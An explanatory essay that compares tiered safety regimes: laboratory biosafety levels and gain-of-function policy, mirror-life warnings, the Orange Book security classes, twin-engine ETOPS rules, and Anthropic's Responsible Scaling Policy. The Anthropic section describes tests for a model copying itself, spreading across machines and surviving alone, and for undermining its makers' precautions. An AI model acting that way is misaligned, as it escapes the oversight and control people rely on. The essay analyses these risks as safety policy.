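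They also disagreed about the fatality figure. Some virologists suspected that many mild infections went unrecorded, in which case the true death rate would be far below 60%. Others saw little evidence of this in surveys of blood samples. Nobody knew whether a virus that passed between ferrets would pass as easily between people.

The written criteria could not settle whether H5N1 work belonged at BSL-3 or BSL-4. The manual's criteria for BSL-4 are whether an agent poses a high individual risk of life-threatening disease and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. These mainly concern the risk to laboratory workers. A worker infected with H5N1 could take an antiviral, which points to BSL-3. The people who wanted BSL-4 were worried about the public, for whom a stored candidate vaccine would be little help in the first months of a pandemic.

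Canada and the United States required different laboratories for the same virus. In 2012, Canada required its highest containment level for the transmissible strains. In February 2013, NIH specified enhanced BSL-3 for them in the Guidelines, with detailed requirements for equipment and for monitoring workers' health. The intermediate grade did have a benefit, because it gave NIH's drafters a set of tried safeguards that they could write down within about a year of the dispute.

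### US policy moves from containment to funding

US officials meanwhile began to ask whether the government should fund such research at all. They issued a policy in 2012 on research that could be misused and another in 2014 on how institutions should oversee it. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a special review for work that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A broader policy issued in 2024 was about to take effect when the president ordered a replacement in May 2025.

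On 20 July 2026, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all four earlier policies and banned federal money for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers experiments on biological agents that are meant to produce any of seven outcomes, do produce one, or carry a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could also seriously harm society. The seven outcomes include increasing an agent's ability to spread and altering the range of hosts it can infect.

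Research that only might lead to such an outcome can still be funded after a new independent body reviews it. Applicants must send that body a plan for reducing risk. The policy defines this as a plan to change the experiment so that no prohibited research takes place, so a plan to do such research more safely doesn't qualify. A better laboratory therefore can't make a banned experiment eligible. Experiments like those of 2011 would presumably be banned whether the laboratory was BSL-3, enhanced BSL-3 or BSL-4.

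The policy also requires federally funded researchers whose work unexpectedly meets the definition to stop immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

Critics have mostly attacked the policy's trigger, which its drafters deliberately changed from a list of agents to a judgement about risk. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the reaction, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, warned that officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research as a whole. The same account describes 40 projects that had been on hold since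 2025 and would stay on hold. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected to the ban itself. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This is the old argument for tiers, that enough containment can make hazardous work acceptable. The government rejects that argument for work with any of seven kinds of outcome.

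Funding agencies had to issue guidance within 120 days, by 17 November 2026. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the agencies have issued it and the new review body is working. The ban applies only to federally funded research. An interagency group is to look at rules for privately funded research, and the policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping all such work in the United States would need legislation.

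### WHO gives up numbered levels

WHO had used four biosafety levels since the first edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* in 1983. In the fourth edition, published in December 2020, it replaced them with three groups of measures. Every laboratory must meet the core requirements, which include good technique, training, handwashing, protective clothing and safe disposal of waste. If an assessment finds a higher risk, the laboratory adds heightened control measures that fit the work, such as a safety cabinet, respirators or inward airflow. Maximum containment measures are for the most dangerous agents.

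To choose controls, staff collect information about the agent and the procedure, then estimate how likely an exposure is and how bad it would be. They review the choice as conditions change. In January 2021 WHO applied the scheme to the virus that causes COVID-19, asking for stricter controls on growing the virus than on routine testing of patients' samples.

One of WHO's two main reasons for the change was that many people assumed a microbe's risk group determined the laboratory's biosafety level, so that a Risk Group 3 agent automatically required a BSL-3 room. This ignores what staff do with the agent.

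The other reason was that poorer countries had built high-containment laboratories, often with donors' money, and then could not afford to run and repair them. Ventilation systems do not protect anyone if they are not maintained. WHO also believed that most laboratory infections came from human error and poor technique, which a more elaborate building does little to prevent.

The objections to WHO's scheme are practical. A small hospital laboratory can look up what it needs under fixed levels, but WHO's scheme requires it to carry out a competent risk assessment, and the places with the least money for ventilation often have the fewest trained assessors. With numbered levels, a funder or visiting scientist also knows roughly what a BSL-3 laboratory contains, whereas "heightened control measures" could mean one extra item or ten. Inspection is harder under WHO's scheme too, because a manager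 who wants to save money may argue for a lower estimate of risk, and the inspector has no list to check the estimate against.

Many governments kept numbered levels. The European Union's law on protecting workers from biological agents still requires them, and the sixth edition of the US manual, also dated 2020, retained BSL-1 to BSL-4 alongside instructions for laboratories to assess their risks. WHO itself allowed much less flexibility for the highest-risk work, and its maximum containment measures still describe the cabinet and suit designs used at BSL-4. Laboratories have the most discretion in the middle of the range, where work varies most and mistakes are usually less serious than at the highest level.

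### The evidence behind routine practice

To choose controls by risk assessment, staff need to know how many organisms it takes to infect somebody and by what route, which disinfectant kills them, and how long that takes. WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the policy institute Chatham House set up a project to find out how much of this was known. Its main paper, *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, appeared in 2023, along with reviews of individual pathogens.

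A working group of 15 people searched databases, official reports and the scientific literature. For each pathogen, they collected evidence on routes of infection, infectious dose, laboratory-acquired infections, escapes from containment, and disinfection methods. The pathogens included some that hospital laboratories handle routinely. One review covered *Shigella*, a common cause of dysentery that laboratories usually handle at BSL-2, and another covered tuberculosis and avian influenza.

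The group found critical gaps in the evidence. Its members worried that a laboratory that lacks data may choose the wrong precautions or far too many. Excessive precautions also cause harm, and the group listed damage to buildings, staff wellbeing and neighbours' trust.

The practices may work despite the missing evidence. There are good reasons to wash hands and work in a cabinet, even if nobody has run a trial for each microbe. The reviews covered only priority pathogens, so their findings apply less to the harmless strains at BSL-1. But they are relevant to whether a tier can be called mature. Laboratories have used BSL-2 safeguards for decades, and the manual's editors have revised the rules several times, but there is still too little evidence about failures to show which safeguards matter most.

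Experience with BSL-4, the highest containment level, is limited by the number of laboratories. Global BioLabs counted 51 in operation in 2023, with three more under construction and 15 planned, across 27 countries. The operating laboratories provide a real record, particularly at the older sites, but many of the planned ones are in countries that have never run a BSL-4 laboratory, so their staff may have much less experience with the tier than staff in Maryland or Winnipeg.

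### Mirror bacteria

All of these revisions concerned organisms that scientists could study, or at least make and test in a laboratory. Mirror bacteria don't exist yet. Many biological molecules can have left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such forms. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Glickstein (2026) estimated that scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

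In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror bacteria, published a warning about them in *Science*. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering their normal defences. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through the environment with little to stop it.

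The scientists advised that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary, and that funders should not support work aimed at creating them. They did not propose a BSL-5, and they did not accept built-in weaknesses, the idea behind the EK2 bacteria of 1976, as a sufficient safeguard. Physical containment depends on people and equipment that sometimes fail, and an engineered weakness might be lost through mutation or removed on purpose. With most pathogens, immunity, treatment or quarantine limits the damage from an occasional failure, but the scientists feared that a single release of a mirror bacterium could be irreversible.

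The warning about mirror life resembles the 1974 letter that asked biologists to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments. Researchers in 1974 already had the technique and wanted to use it, and the pause lasted only until NIH had written its tiers. With mirror life there are years to decide, and the scientists who gave the warning have so far not asked for conditions under which the work could go ahead.

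They did want research on mirror molecules to continue, because these may make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly. But getting from a single mirror protein to a living mirror cell would take a lot of work, with no obvious place to stop. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports broad agreement that nobody should create mirror life, but found that preventing it was proving difficult. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want an outright ban, while others would accept heavy restrictions.

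The clearest decision so far is in a footnote to the US policy of July 2026, which bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The policy lists this under making a biological agent more harmful, which is slightly odd because a mirror organism would not be a modified version of any existing agent. Purely computational work, including the design of new agents, is permitted unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people that the government has listed as a concern. According to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, so a privately funded American laboratory could still legally try to create a mirror organism. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, which means at least twice before the earliest date in Glickstein's estimate.

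## Rules before practice and practice before rules: computer security classes and twin-engine flights

The laboratory levels mixed tried safeguards with guesses, so it is hard to tell from them alone whether to write rules early or late. Two other US standards are closer to the extremes. The Department of Defense published the top grade of its computer security classes in 1983, before any product had earned it, and waited for industry to build products that could. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended in steps how far twin-engine airliners could fly from an airport, and wrote the requirements for the longest early step only after airlines had flown at the step below for more than three years.

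### Seven classes for trusted computers

In the late 1960s, military users began sharing large computers, and people with different security clearances wanted to use the same machine. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers cleared for Secret material to work on a system that also held Top Secret data. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), an expert panel proposed a solution in 1972, in which a core of software would check every attempt to read or change information. The core had to be tamperproof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse completely.

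The Defense Department opened a computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981. Its staff and advisers wrote the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. They published it in August 1983, and in December 1985 the department made a revised edition its official standard. Manufacturers submitted products voluntarily, and the centre evaluated them free of charge.

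The table describes the seven classes. The counts come from Lipner's figures for 1984 to 1998 and include repeat evaluations of new versions, so the number of distinct products is smaller.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: for products that failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Logins, and users who decide who else may read their files | 1 |
| C2 | A log that traces security events to individual people | 32 |
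| B1 | Labels such as "Secret" that the system enforces whatever users want | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, and a search for hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A protected core simple enough to analyse thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | The features of B3, with a formally specified and verified design | 4 |

The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) used a risk index to determine the minimum class required in a given setting. The index rose with the gap between the most sensitive data on a machine and the least trusted person allowed to use it.

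The standard had no real pause rule. The officials who approved a system for use stayed responsible for its security, and if nobody sold a product of the right class, they could accept a lower one. Purchasers announced strict requirements and then waived them.

### What A1 required

A1 added no security features to B3. It added evidence. The Department of Defense (1985) listed five things that a manufacturer had to do:

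- write a mathematical model of the security policy and prove it consistent
- write a formal specification of what the protected core does
- show that the specification agrees with the model, using formal proof wherever tools for it existed
- show, by informal argument, that the actual hardware and software match the specification
- use formal methods to look for covert channels, which are indirect ways of passing information, such as one program filling a disk so that another can notice

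The mathematical proofs therefore covered the design but not the code. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automated theorem provers, complained in 1985 that a verified design should not be trusted until someone had shown that the running program implemented it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended proving only the design. He argued that proving the code was pointless if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct, its manufacturer would be several versions ahead.

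Both had a point, but the drafters had little choice. There were probably fewer than 200 trained verification specialists in the world. In one of the few projects that had finished a proof of its code, each specialist had verified perhaps two to six lines a day. At that speed, one specialist would have needed 33 to 100 years to verify the security core that Digital Equipment Corporation later built for its VAX computers, which had almost 50,000 executable statements.

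### The class that the drafters took out

The first public draft, in May 1982, had an eighth class, A2, which would have required proof that the code itself matched the design. Schaefer (2004), who was the centre's chief scientist and one of the drafters, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that he and his colleagues had tried to name a real system, finished or planned, as an example of each class. They named four candidates for A1, which they thought was just at the state of the art, but none for A2.

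They deleted A2 in January 1983. Schaefer says it made no sense to define a class that nobody could meet and that they would have to redefine if the technology ever arrived. They replaced it with a short section headed "Beyond Class (A1)", which the Department of Defense described as a guide for future work. It said most of the improvements envisaged were "beyond current technology". It mentioned proof of the source code where feasible, tests generated automatically from the specification, checks on the compiler, and a design team whose members all had security clearances.

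This tier had a direction and a few intended outcomes but no test for products to pass. It took almost no effort to write, and it let researchers see where the standard was heading. But even this rough outline caused some trouble. Schaefer recalls at least one government purchaser who demanded an A2 product so that it would not become obsolete.

The standard's rules had some basis in practice. According to Jelen, in *A Stab at A2 Criteria*, an article for an NSA journal, the drafters had checked that each requirement rested on at least three worked examples of the technique. Jelen and a co-author wanted to revive A2 and proposed applying the same test before it became official. But a working example of each technique is much less than a finished product that combines them all. The four A1 candidates were government-funded developments, and none had been through an evaluation. Schaefer concluded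 that "not enough of what we thought was reduced to practice" really had been.

Even the drafters' examples failed to meet the criteria for their expected classes. One A1 candidate ran several virtual computers on one machine, and its core could not identify which person was using each one. Schaefer says it would have fallen to D, the bottom class, because it could not hold individual users accountable. IBM's security package RACF was the model for C2 but received only C1. Lipner remembers that it did not clear old data from reused storage, while Schaefer blames a feature that let customers switch off the log. Either way, the drafters had misjudged a product already on the market, so they probably had not judged A1 well either.

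Nobody added a class A2 to the Orange Book. In 2009 a team in Australia did prove the code of a small operating-system core correct, about 8,700 lines, but by then the US government had stopped evaluating products against the book.

### Why so few products reached A1

In 1985, Honeywell's SCOMP, a small secure computer descended from an Air Force project, became the first product to reach A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company dropped the formal work.

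Delays added up in Digital's project. The company conceived its VAX security core in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but full trials with customers began only in late 1989. By then the computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models, and many customers had moved from shared machines to individual workstations. Export controls would have made the system hard to sell even to NATO allies. Digital cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, thought there were too few buyers. That view also defends his own decision, but IBM made a similar choice when it gave away its B2 version of the Xenix operating system.

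Evaluation was also slow, because the drafters had used words such as "object" and "module" that different engineers understood differently, and evaluators had to settle what each requirement meant for each new design. Schaefer says a single interpretation took anything from weeks to years. Like case law, interpretations were binding on later products, and they tended to add requirements. Manufacturers sometimes abandoned a product because its hardware had become obsolete while they waited. If a product passed, the version on sale was usually several releases ahead of the certified one.

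The centre could have fixed some of the wording, but its managers allowed no further substantive changes after August 1983 because reopening the text might have delayed its approval as a department-wide standard. Schaefer found it painful to defend criteria he knew to be flawed. NIH had the same trouble with its recombinant DNA rules until it adopted a procedure for amending them.

Purchasing decisions made the problem worse. When Honeywell's Multics was the only product rated B2, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require B2 because only one company could compete. Agencies therefore could not easily require a class until several products had reached it, and companies had little reason to build those products until agencies required them. Other purchasers asked for A1 when B1 would have been enough, since all their users already had clearance for nearly everything on the machine.

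Schaefer and Lipner disagree about what went wrong. Schaefer still thinks seven fixed classes were the right design, and puts much of the blame on vague wording, slow interpretation and a shortage of experienced evaluators. Lipner thinks customers did not want what the upper classes offered. In a Navy experiment with military email, strict enforcement of labels made the system almost unusable, and commercial buyers saw no need for labels. Lipner's explanation seems stronger, because faster evaluation would have saved some products but would not have made Honeywell's 5% much larger.

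In the late 1980s the centre adopted a more modest goal, "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Most large manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at that level, and the features it required are now common, although Lipner doubts whether the programme deserves the credit. C2 required features that add-on products already provided in 1982. Most evaluated systems were in classes close to existing practice, with very few in the classes ahead of it.

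### The Common Criteria

European governments wrote their own schemes, partly because the US one was open only to American companies. They also objected to the way the Orange Book tied features to evidence. A manufacturer who proved a very simple device correct could not earn a high class for it, because the high classes also required many features.

The Common Criteria, which replaced the American and European schemes at the end of the 1990s, separated what a product does from how thoroughly it has been checked. Its seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, measure only the checking. EAL7 requires a formally verified design and is the nearest successor to A1. The change helped makers of simple devices, and smart-card chips now commonly reach EAL5 or higher. General-purpose operating systems have mostly stopped at EAL4.

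The top levels never gained wide international recognition. The governments in the scheme at first accepted one another's certificates only up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2, but kept EAL4 for products evaluated against a specification the members had agreed for that product type. A separate European arrangement recognizes higher levels for a few kinds of device, including smart cards. Elsewhere, a company with an EAL7 certificate has to persuade each foreign government that the extra evidence has value.

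The United States retreated further in the same year. According to Lipner, the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specified features. By then, independent researchers had shown that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. That finding is evidence against the documentation-heavy evaluations of the middle levels, but it provides little evidence about A1 because there were too few A1 products to compare.

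### From 60 minutes to 180

In 1953, a US rule set a strict default for airliners with two or three engines: they had to stay within 60 minutes' flight of a suitable airport, at the speed they could maintain with one engine stopped. Piston engines failed often, and an aircraft that lost one needed to land soon. Regulators exempted three-engine jets in 1964, according to the timeline in Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018), but twin-engine jets stayed under the rule. They had to take indirect routes across the North Atlantic to stay within reach of airports in Greenland and Iceland.

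In 1985 the FAA began to allow exceptions under a programme it called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". An airline could take certain twin-engine aircraft up to 120 minutes from an airport if the FAA had approved both the combination of aircraft and engine and the airline's maintenance and flight procedures. TWA was first, with the Boeing 767. On its Paris route the 767 burned about 7,000 pounds less fuel an hour than the three-engine aircraft it replaced, according to MiGFlug's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*. That saves about 22 tonnes of fuel over a seven-hour crossing.

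The FAA issued the requirements for 180 minutes in a circular dated 30 December 1988. An airline that wanted the longer limit needed about a year's experience flying the same aircraft and engines at 120 minutes. The engines also needed a better record across all the airlines that used them.

| Limit | Permitted rate of engine shutdowns in flight | Chance that the second engine also stops during a diversion of maximum length |
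|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | About 1 per 20,000 engine-hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | About 1 per 50,000 engine-hours | About 1 in 17,000 |

The last column is the shutdown rate multiplied by the length of the diversion. A 180-minute diversion keeps the aircraft on one engine 50% longer than a 120-minute one, but the stricter shutdown rate still lowers the chance of losing that engine too. If the FAA had kept the old rate, the chance would have risen to about 1 in 6,700.

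The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the two engines fail independently. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 on an extended flight developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic, lost both engines and glided to a runway in the Azores, where everybody survived. Nobody could have predicted that accident from a record of single shutdowns, however long. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the rule that put the programme into permanent regulations, deals separately with running out of fuel, fires in the cargo hold and loss of cabin pressure. A longer diversion makes each of these harder to survive even if the engines run perfectly. For example, the fire suppression system has to last until the aircraft lands.

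Later extensions followed demand for particular routes. The FAA had criteria for 138 minutes, which is 120 plus 15%, and in 2000 it allowed 207 minutes for some flights over the North Pacific. The 2007 rule made longer limits possible and extended the programme, which began as an exception for twins, to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on very remote routes. PlaneFYI's *ETOPS Explained* lists ratings of 240, 330 and 370 minutes.

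### The Boeing 777

Airlines were buying Boeing's next twin, the 777, for long ocean routes. Under the usual sequence, they would first have had to fly it on shorter routes for a year or two to build a service record. Boeing did not want to wait, so it asked the FAA for 180-minute approval from the day of delivery.

The FAA had to write special conditions for this, which required Boeing to go through the problems on its earlier airliners and show how the new design prevented each one. An engine had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on a test stand. A complete aircraft then had to make 1,000 flights under conditions similar to airline service, including long diversions on one engine. Boeing also gave the 777 spare generators and other backup systems. The FAA granted the approval at the end of May 1995, about a week before United Airlines carried the first passengers.

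The tests could not have shown that the engines met the required shutdown rate. If all 1,000 flights had lasted five hours, the two engines would have run for a total of 10,000 hours, with only 0.2 shutdowns expected at the permitted rate. Engines that shut down at ten times that rate would still have had about one chance in seven of completing the tests without a shutdown. The approval therefore depended on the argument that engineers knew why earlier engines had shut down, had removed those causes, and had found no new ones under hard use.

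Boeing could not have made this argument in 1985. By the time of the 777, twin-engine airliners had been flying extended routes for ten years, so Boeing could use the records of earlier aircraft and a demanding set of tests in place of the 777's own service record.

Airways' *ETOPS History Evolution Applications* reports that European regulators wanted to see trouble-free service first. They held their own airlines to 120 minutes, for a year according to Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*. This was also reasonable, because a year of ordinary flying might expose maintenance mistakes that Boeing's own test crews would not make, and European airlines could still use the aircraft on most routes in the meantime.

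The FAA has since allowed both approaches. Under an appendix to its *AC 120-42B* (2008), which replaced the 1988 circular, an airline can build up experience with an aircraft before it applies, or use an accelerated method and show that its procedures are ready without that experience.

### Four differences between the cases

Regulators can measure the hazard at the lower tier because an engine that stops 100 minutes from an airport is the same kind of event as one that stops 170 minutes away, and crews notice it immediately. A fleet of 50 twin-engine planes flying ten hours a day accumulates 365,000 engine-hours a year. At the shutdown rate allowed for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, the fleet would have about seven shutdowns a year, enough for a regulator to see whether it is roughly on target.

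Computer security had no such count. Schaefer recalls that a fresh team of testers could usually break into a system within a couple of weeks, even after its maker had corrected every flaw found by earlier teams, so a clean test mostly showed the limits of the testers. The classes also addressed different threats. In Jelen's description, the classes up to B1 protect mainly against accidents, B2 to A1 protect against deliberate break-ins, and A2 would have begun to deal with sabotage by the people who build the system. The drafters would have learned very little from ten years without incident at C2 about whether A1 could keep out a determined spy, so they had to write the upper classes from theory or leave them unwritten.

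People applied the flight rules far more often than the computer security criteria. Airlines fly extended routes every day, so the FAA had a great deal of new evidence when it revised its requirements in 1988 and 2007. The computer security centre and its successors completed 76 evaluations in 15 years, about five a year, and only four were at A1. With so few cases, each disputed word could hold up a product, and nobody could tell whether a requirement was mistaken or just unfamiliar. The managers' refusal to change the text therefore did more harm than it would have if evaluations had been frequent enough to settle its meaning through use.

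The 60-minute rule cost airlines fuel on every crossing. They could end that cost by producing good evidence, so they and Boeing had every reason to collect it. They also had an incentive to press for approval too early, so it mattered that the regulator could refuse. If it did, the aircraft would keep flying the longer route, which was the safe default.

Under the Orange Book, manufacturers paid for years of development and then for the delay in evaluation. The benefit went to agencies, which could instead buy a cheaper product and accept the risk. An agency that did so kept working, and if a spy later read its files, the loss might go unnoticed for years. So agencies felt little pressure to wait for more secure computers, even though they had the most to lose.

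The FAA could let airlines learn at 120 minutes because most of the failures they would learn from hurt nobody. When one engine stops, the crew diverts, the passengers are late, and mechanics can take the engine apart to find out what went wrong. A failure at a lower computer class was often survivable too, especially if everyone on the machine had a clearance, but it might leave no trace. Jelen calls sabotage of a computer "virtually undetectable", and stolen information cannot be taken back. Even if the Defense Department had insisted on years of experience at B2 before it wrote A1, it would have learned mainly from the break-ins that somebody noticed.

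## Anthropic's promise to define each AI safety level before reaching it, 2023 to 2025

The Defense Department defined all its computer security classes at the start, while the FAA extended its flight limits as airlines gained experience. Anthropic took a middle course in September 2023. It wrote rules for the tier its models were in and the next one up, and promised to keep its rules one tier ahead of its models. It withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025 and released its first model under ASL-3 safeguards less than eight weeks later.

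### The mechanism of September 2023

Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures addressed the danger of merely having a model, since a thief might copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic had to have these in place before training a model at the relevant level. Deployment measures addressed what people might do with the model and had to be ready before anyone used it.

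ASL-1 covered models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as chess programs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. Claude 2 could sometimes supply information about weapons that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be much use. Either of two findings would move a model to ASL-3.

One trigger was that access to the model substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic set no test for this trigger. It was still working out with biosecurity experts which attackers and skills mattered, and it admitted that people disagreed about every part of the problem.

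The other trigger was a 50% pass rate on tasks that test whether a model can copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic developed the test with ARC Evals, an AI testing group now called METR. Each task would take a human expert two to eight hours. The five examples ranged from adding a feature to open-source web software to writing a program that spread by itself across unprotected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, each costing up to about $1,000. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

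A model counted as having a dangerous ability if further training, at less than 1% of the cost of the original training, could bring that ability out, because someone who stole the model could do the same training. A model could therefore fall under ASL-3 even if it had been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Anthropic specified some ASL-3 safeguards as outcomes and others as exact controls. The security measures were meant to stop most non-state attackers and make stealing the weights expensive even for a state. An appendix listed controls, such as sweeping the premises for intrusions and giving staff only indirect access to the weights. Anthropic could release a model only if world-class experts, after at least many dozens of hours on each subject, failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Automated systems would monitor for misuse, and records of the model's inputs and outputs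 would be kept for at least 30 days.

A model can gain abilities during training, so to notice them in time, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The company aimed to set the tests so that they gave a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would score just under the warning mark at one test, and its effective compute would then grow fourfold before the next. It would still need to grow another 1.5-fold (six divided by four) for the model to become dangerous. This works only if abilities grow smoothly with computing power and somebody can estimate the dangerous level.

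If a test gave a warning and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the warning was false. After a false warning, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

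### Two wordings of one promise

Anthropic stated the iterative commitment in two ways. Early in the policy, it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In its list of commitments, it promised to define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, by which it meant before it continued training after the ASL-3 tests gave a warning.

The wordings differ in both content and timing. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that "ASL" followed by a number mainly referred to a set of safety measures, so under the first wording, defining ASL-4 should have meant writing its safeguards. The second wording required only tests, but its deadline came earlier, because the ASL-3 tests were supposed to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 review by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues for the policy institute IAPS, takes the narrower reading of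 the promise. Its summary lists ASL-4 capabilities and tests as things Anthropic still had to define, and doesn't mention safeguards.

Anthropic also guessed at what ASL-4 might contain, while warning that the final version would probably look quite different. A model might belong there for any of these reasons:

- AI had become the biggest threat to national security in some important field, for example hacking or bioweapons.
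- The model could clearly survive and copy itself in the real world, although people could still stop it with a focused effort.
- Its weights would give a malicious AI project a massive boost.

Anthropic guessed that the safeguards would include outside audits, an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine its makers' precautions, and security strong enough to make theft prohibitively costly for a state, even with the help of many employees. It expected this security to need new research and several years of planning.

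Anderson-Samways and colleagues praised the commitment to pause and wanted other companies to copy it, but they thought the triggers were too vague and probably too high. Regulators in other industries tolerate at most a yearly chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people. Anderson-Samways and colleagues read the tentative ASL-4 misuse trigger as the point at which AI added as much risk as all other sources together. One estimate puts the chance of a biological catastrophe without AI at about one in 100 a year, so a model could add a risk 100 times the loosest limit used elsewhere before it reached ASL-4. They also objected that, because the estimate is very uncertain, a company could choose whichever baseline suited it.

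### October 2024: outcomes replace controls

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its rules and found four lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, although its text arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step. In one field, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody could predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

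Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) used "ASL" only for sets of safeguards and no longer for models. A separate list of capability thresholds now determined when stricter safeguards were due. The misuse trigger became the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Cyberattacks had been part of the original misuse trigger, but version 2.0 moved them to a watch list with no threshold.

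Anthropic turned the self-copying trigger into a "checkpoint". A model that could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks would now prompt more tests and faster preparation, but would not by itself require ASL-3. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and now believed that abilities at that level did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

This was probably a reasonable correction. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique posted to an online forum, pointed out that the test's five tasks were a small sample. A model that could pass exactly half of all such tasks would have an even chance of passing two or fewer of any five, and so of seeming to fall short. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting a badly chosen trigger or removing an inconvenient one, and Anthropic made the change while its models were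 improving.

A new trigger covered AI research. A model would reach it if it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it could speed up AI progress enough to fit two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year at that rate, so two years of progress meant roughly a 1,000-fold increase.

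Most of the exact figures for testing disappeared. General requirements replaced the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule, and the three-month interval became six months. In place of fixed tests, staff had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

For ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic replaced many detailed controls with outcomes to achieve and criteria for showing that it had achieved them, so that it could adapt as it learned more about risks and possible safeguards. On the same day, it published a long description, which it called non-binding, of the controls it planned to use. These included software that screens conversations as they happen, decoy copies of the model weights to catch thieves, and a requirement that a second employee approve access to the real weights.

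The pause rule became looser too. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could now use interim measures, provided those measures gave the same level of assurance. It would pause training any later model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security. In 2023 it had said it might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI, and would consult governments first. Now it said it might lower the required safeguards if any other leading developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

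Anthropic kept a version of the iterative commitment. It wrote that it would add the thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards to the policy and test any model that needed ASL-3 against those thresholds before release.

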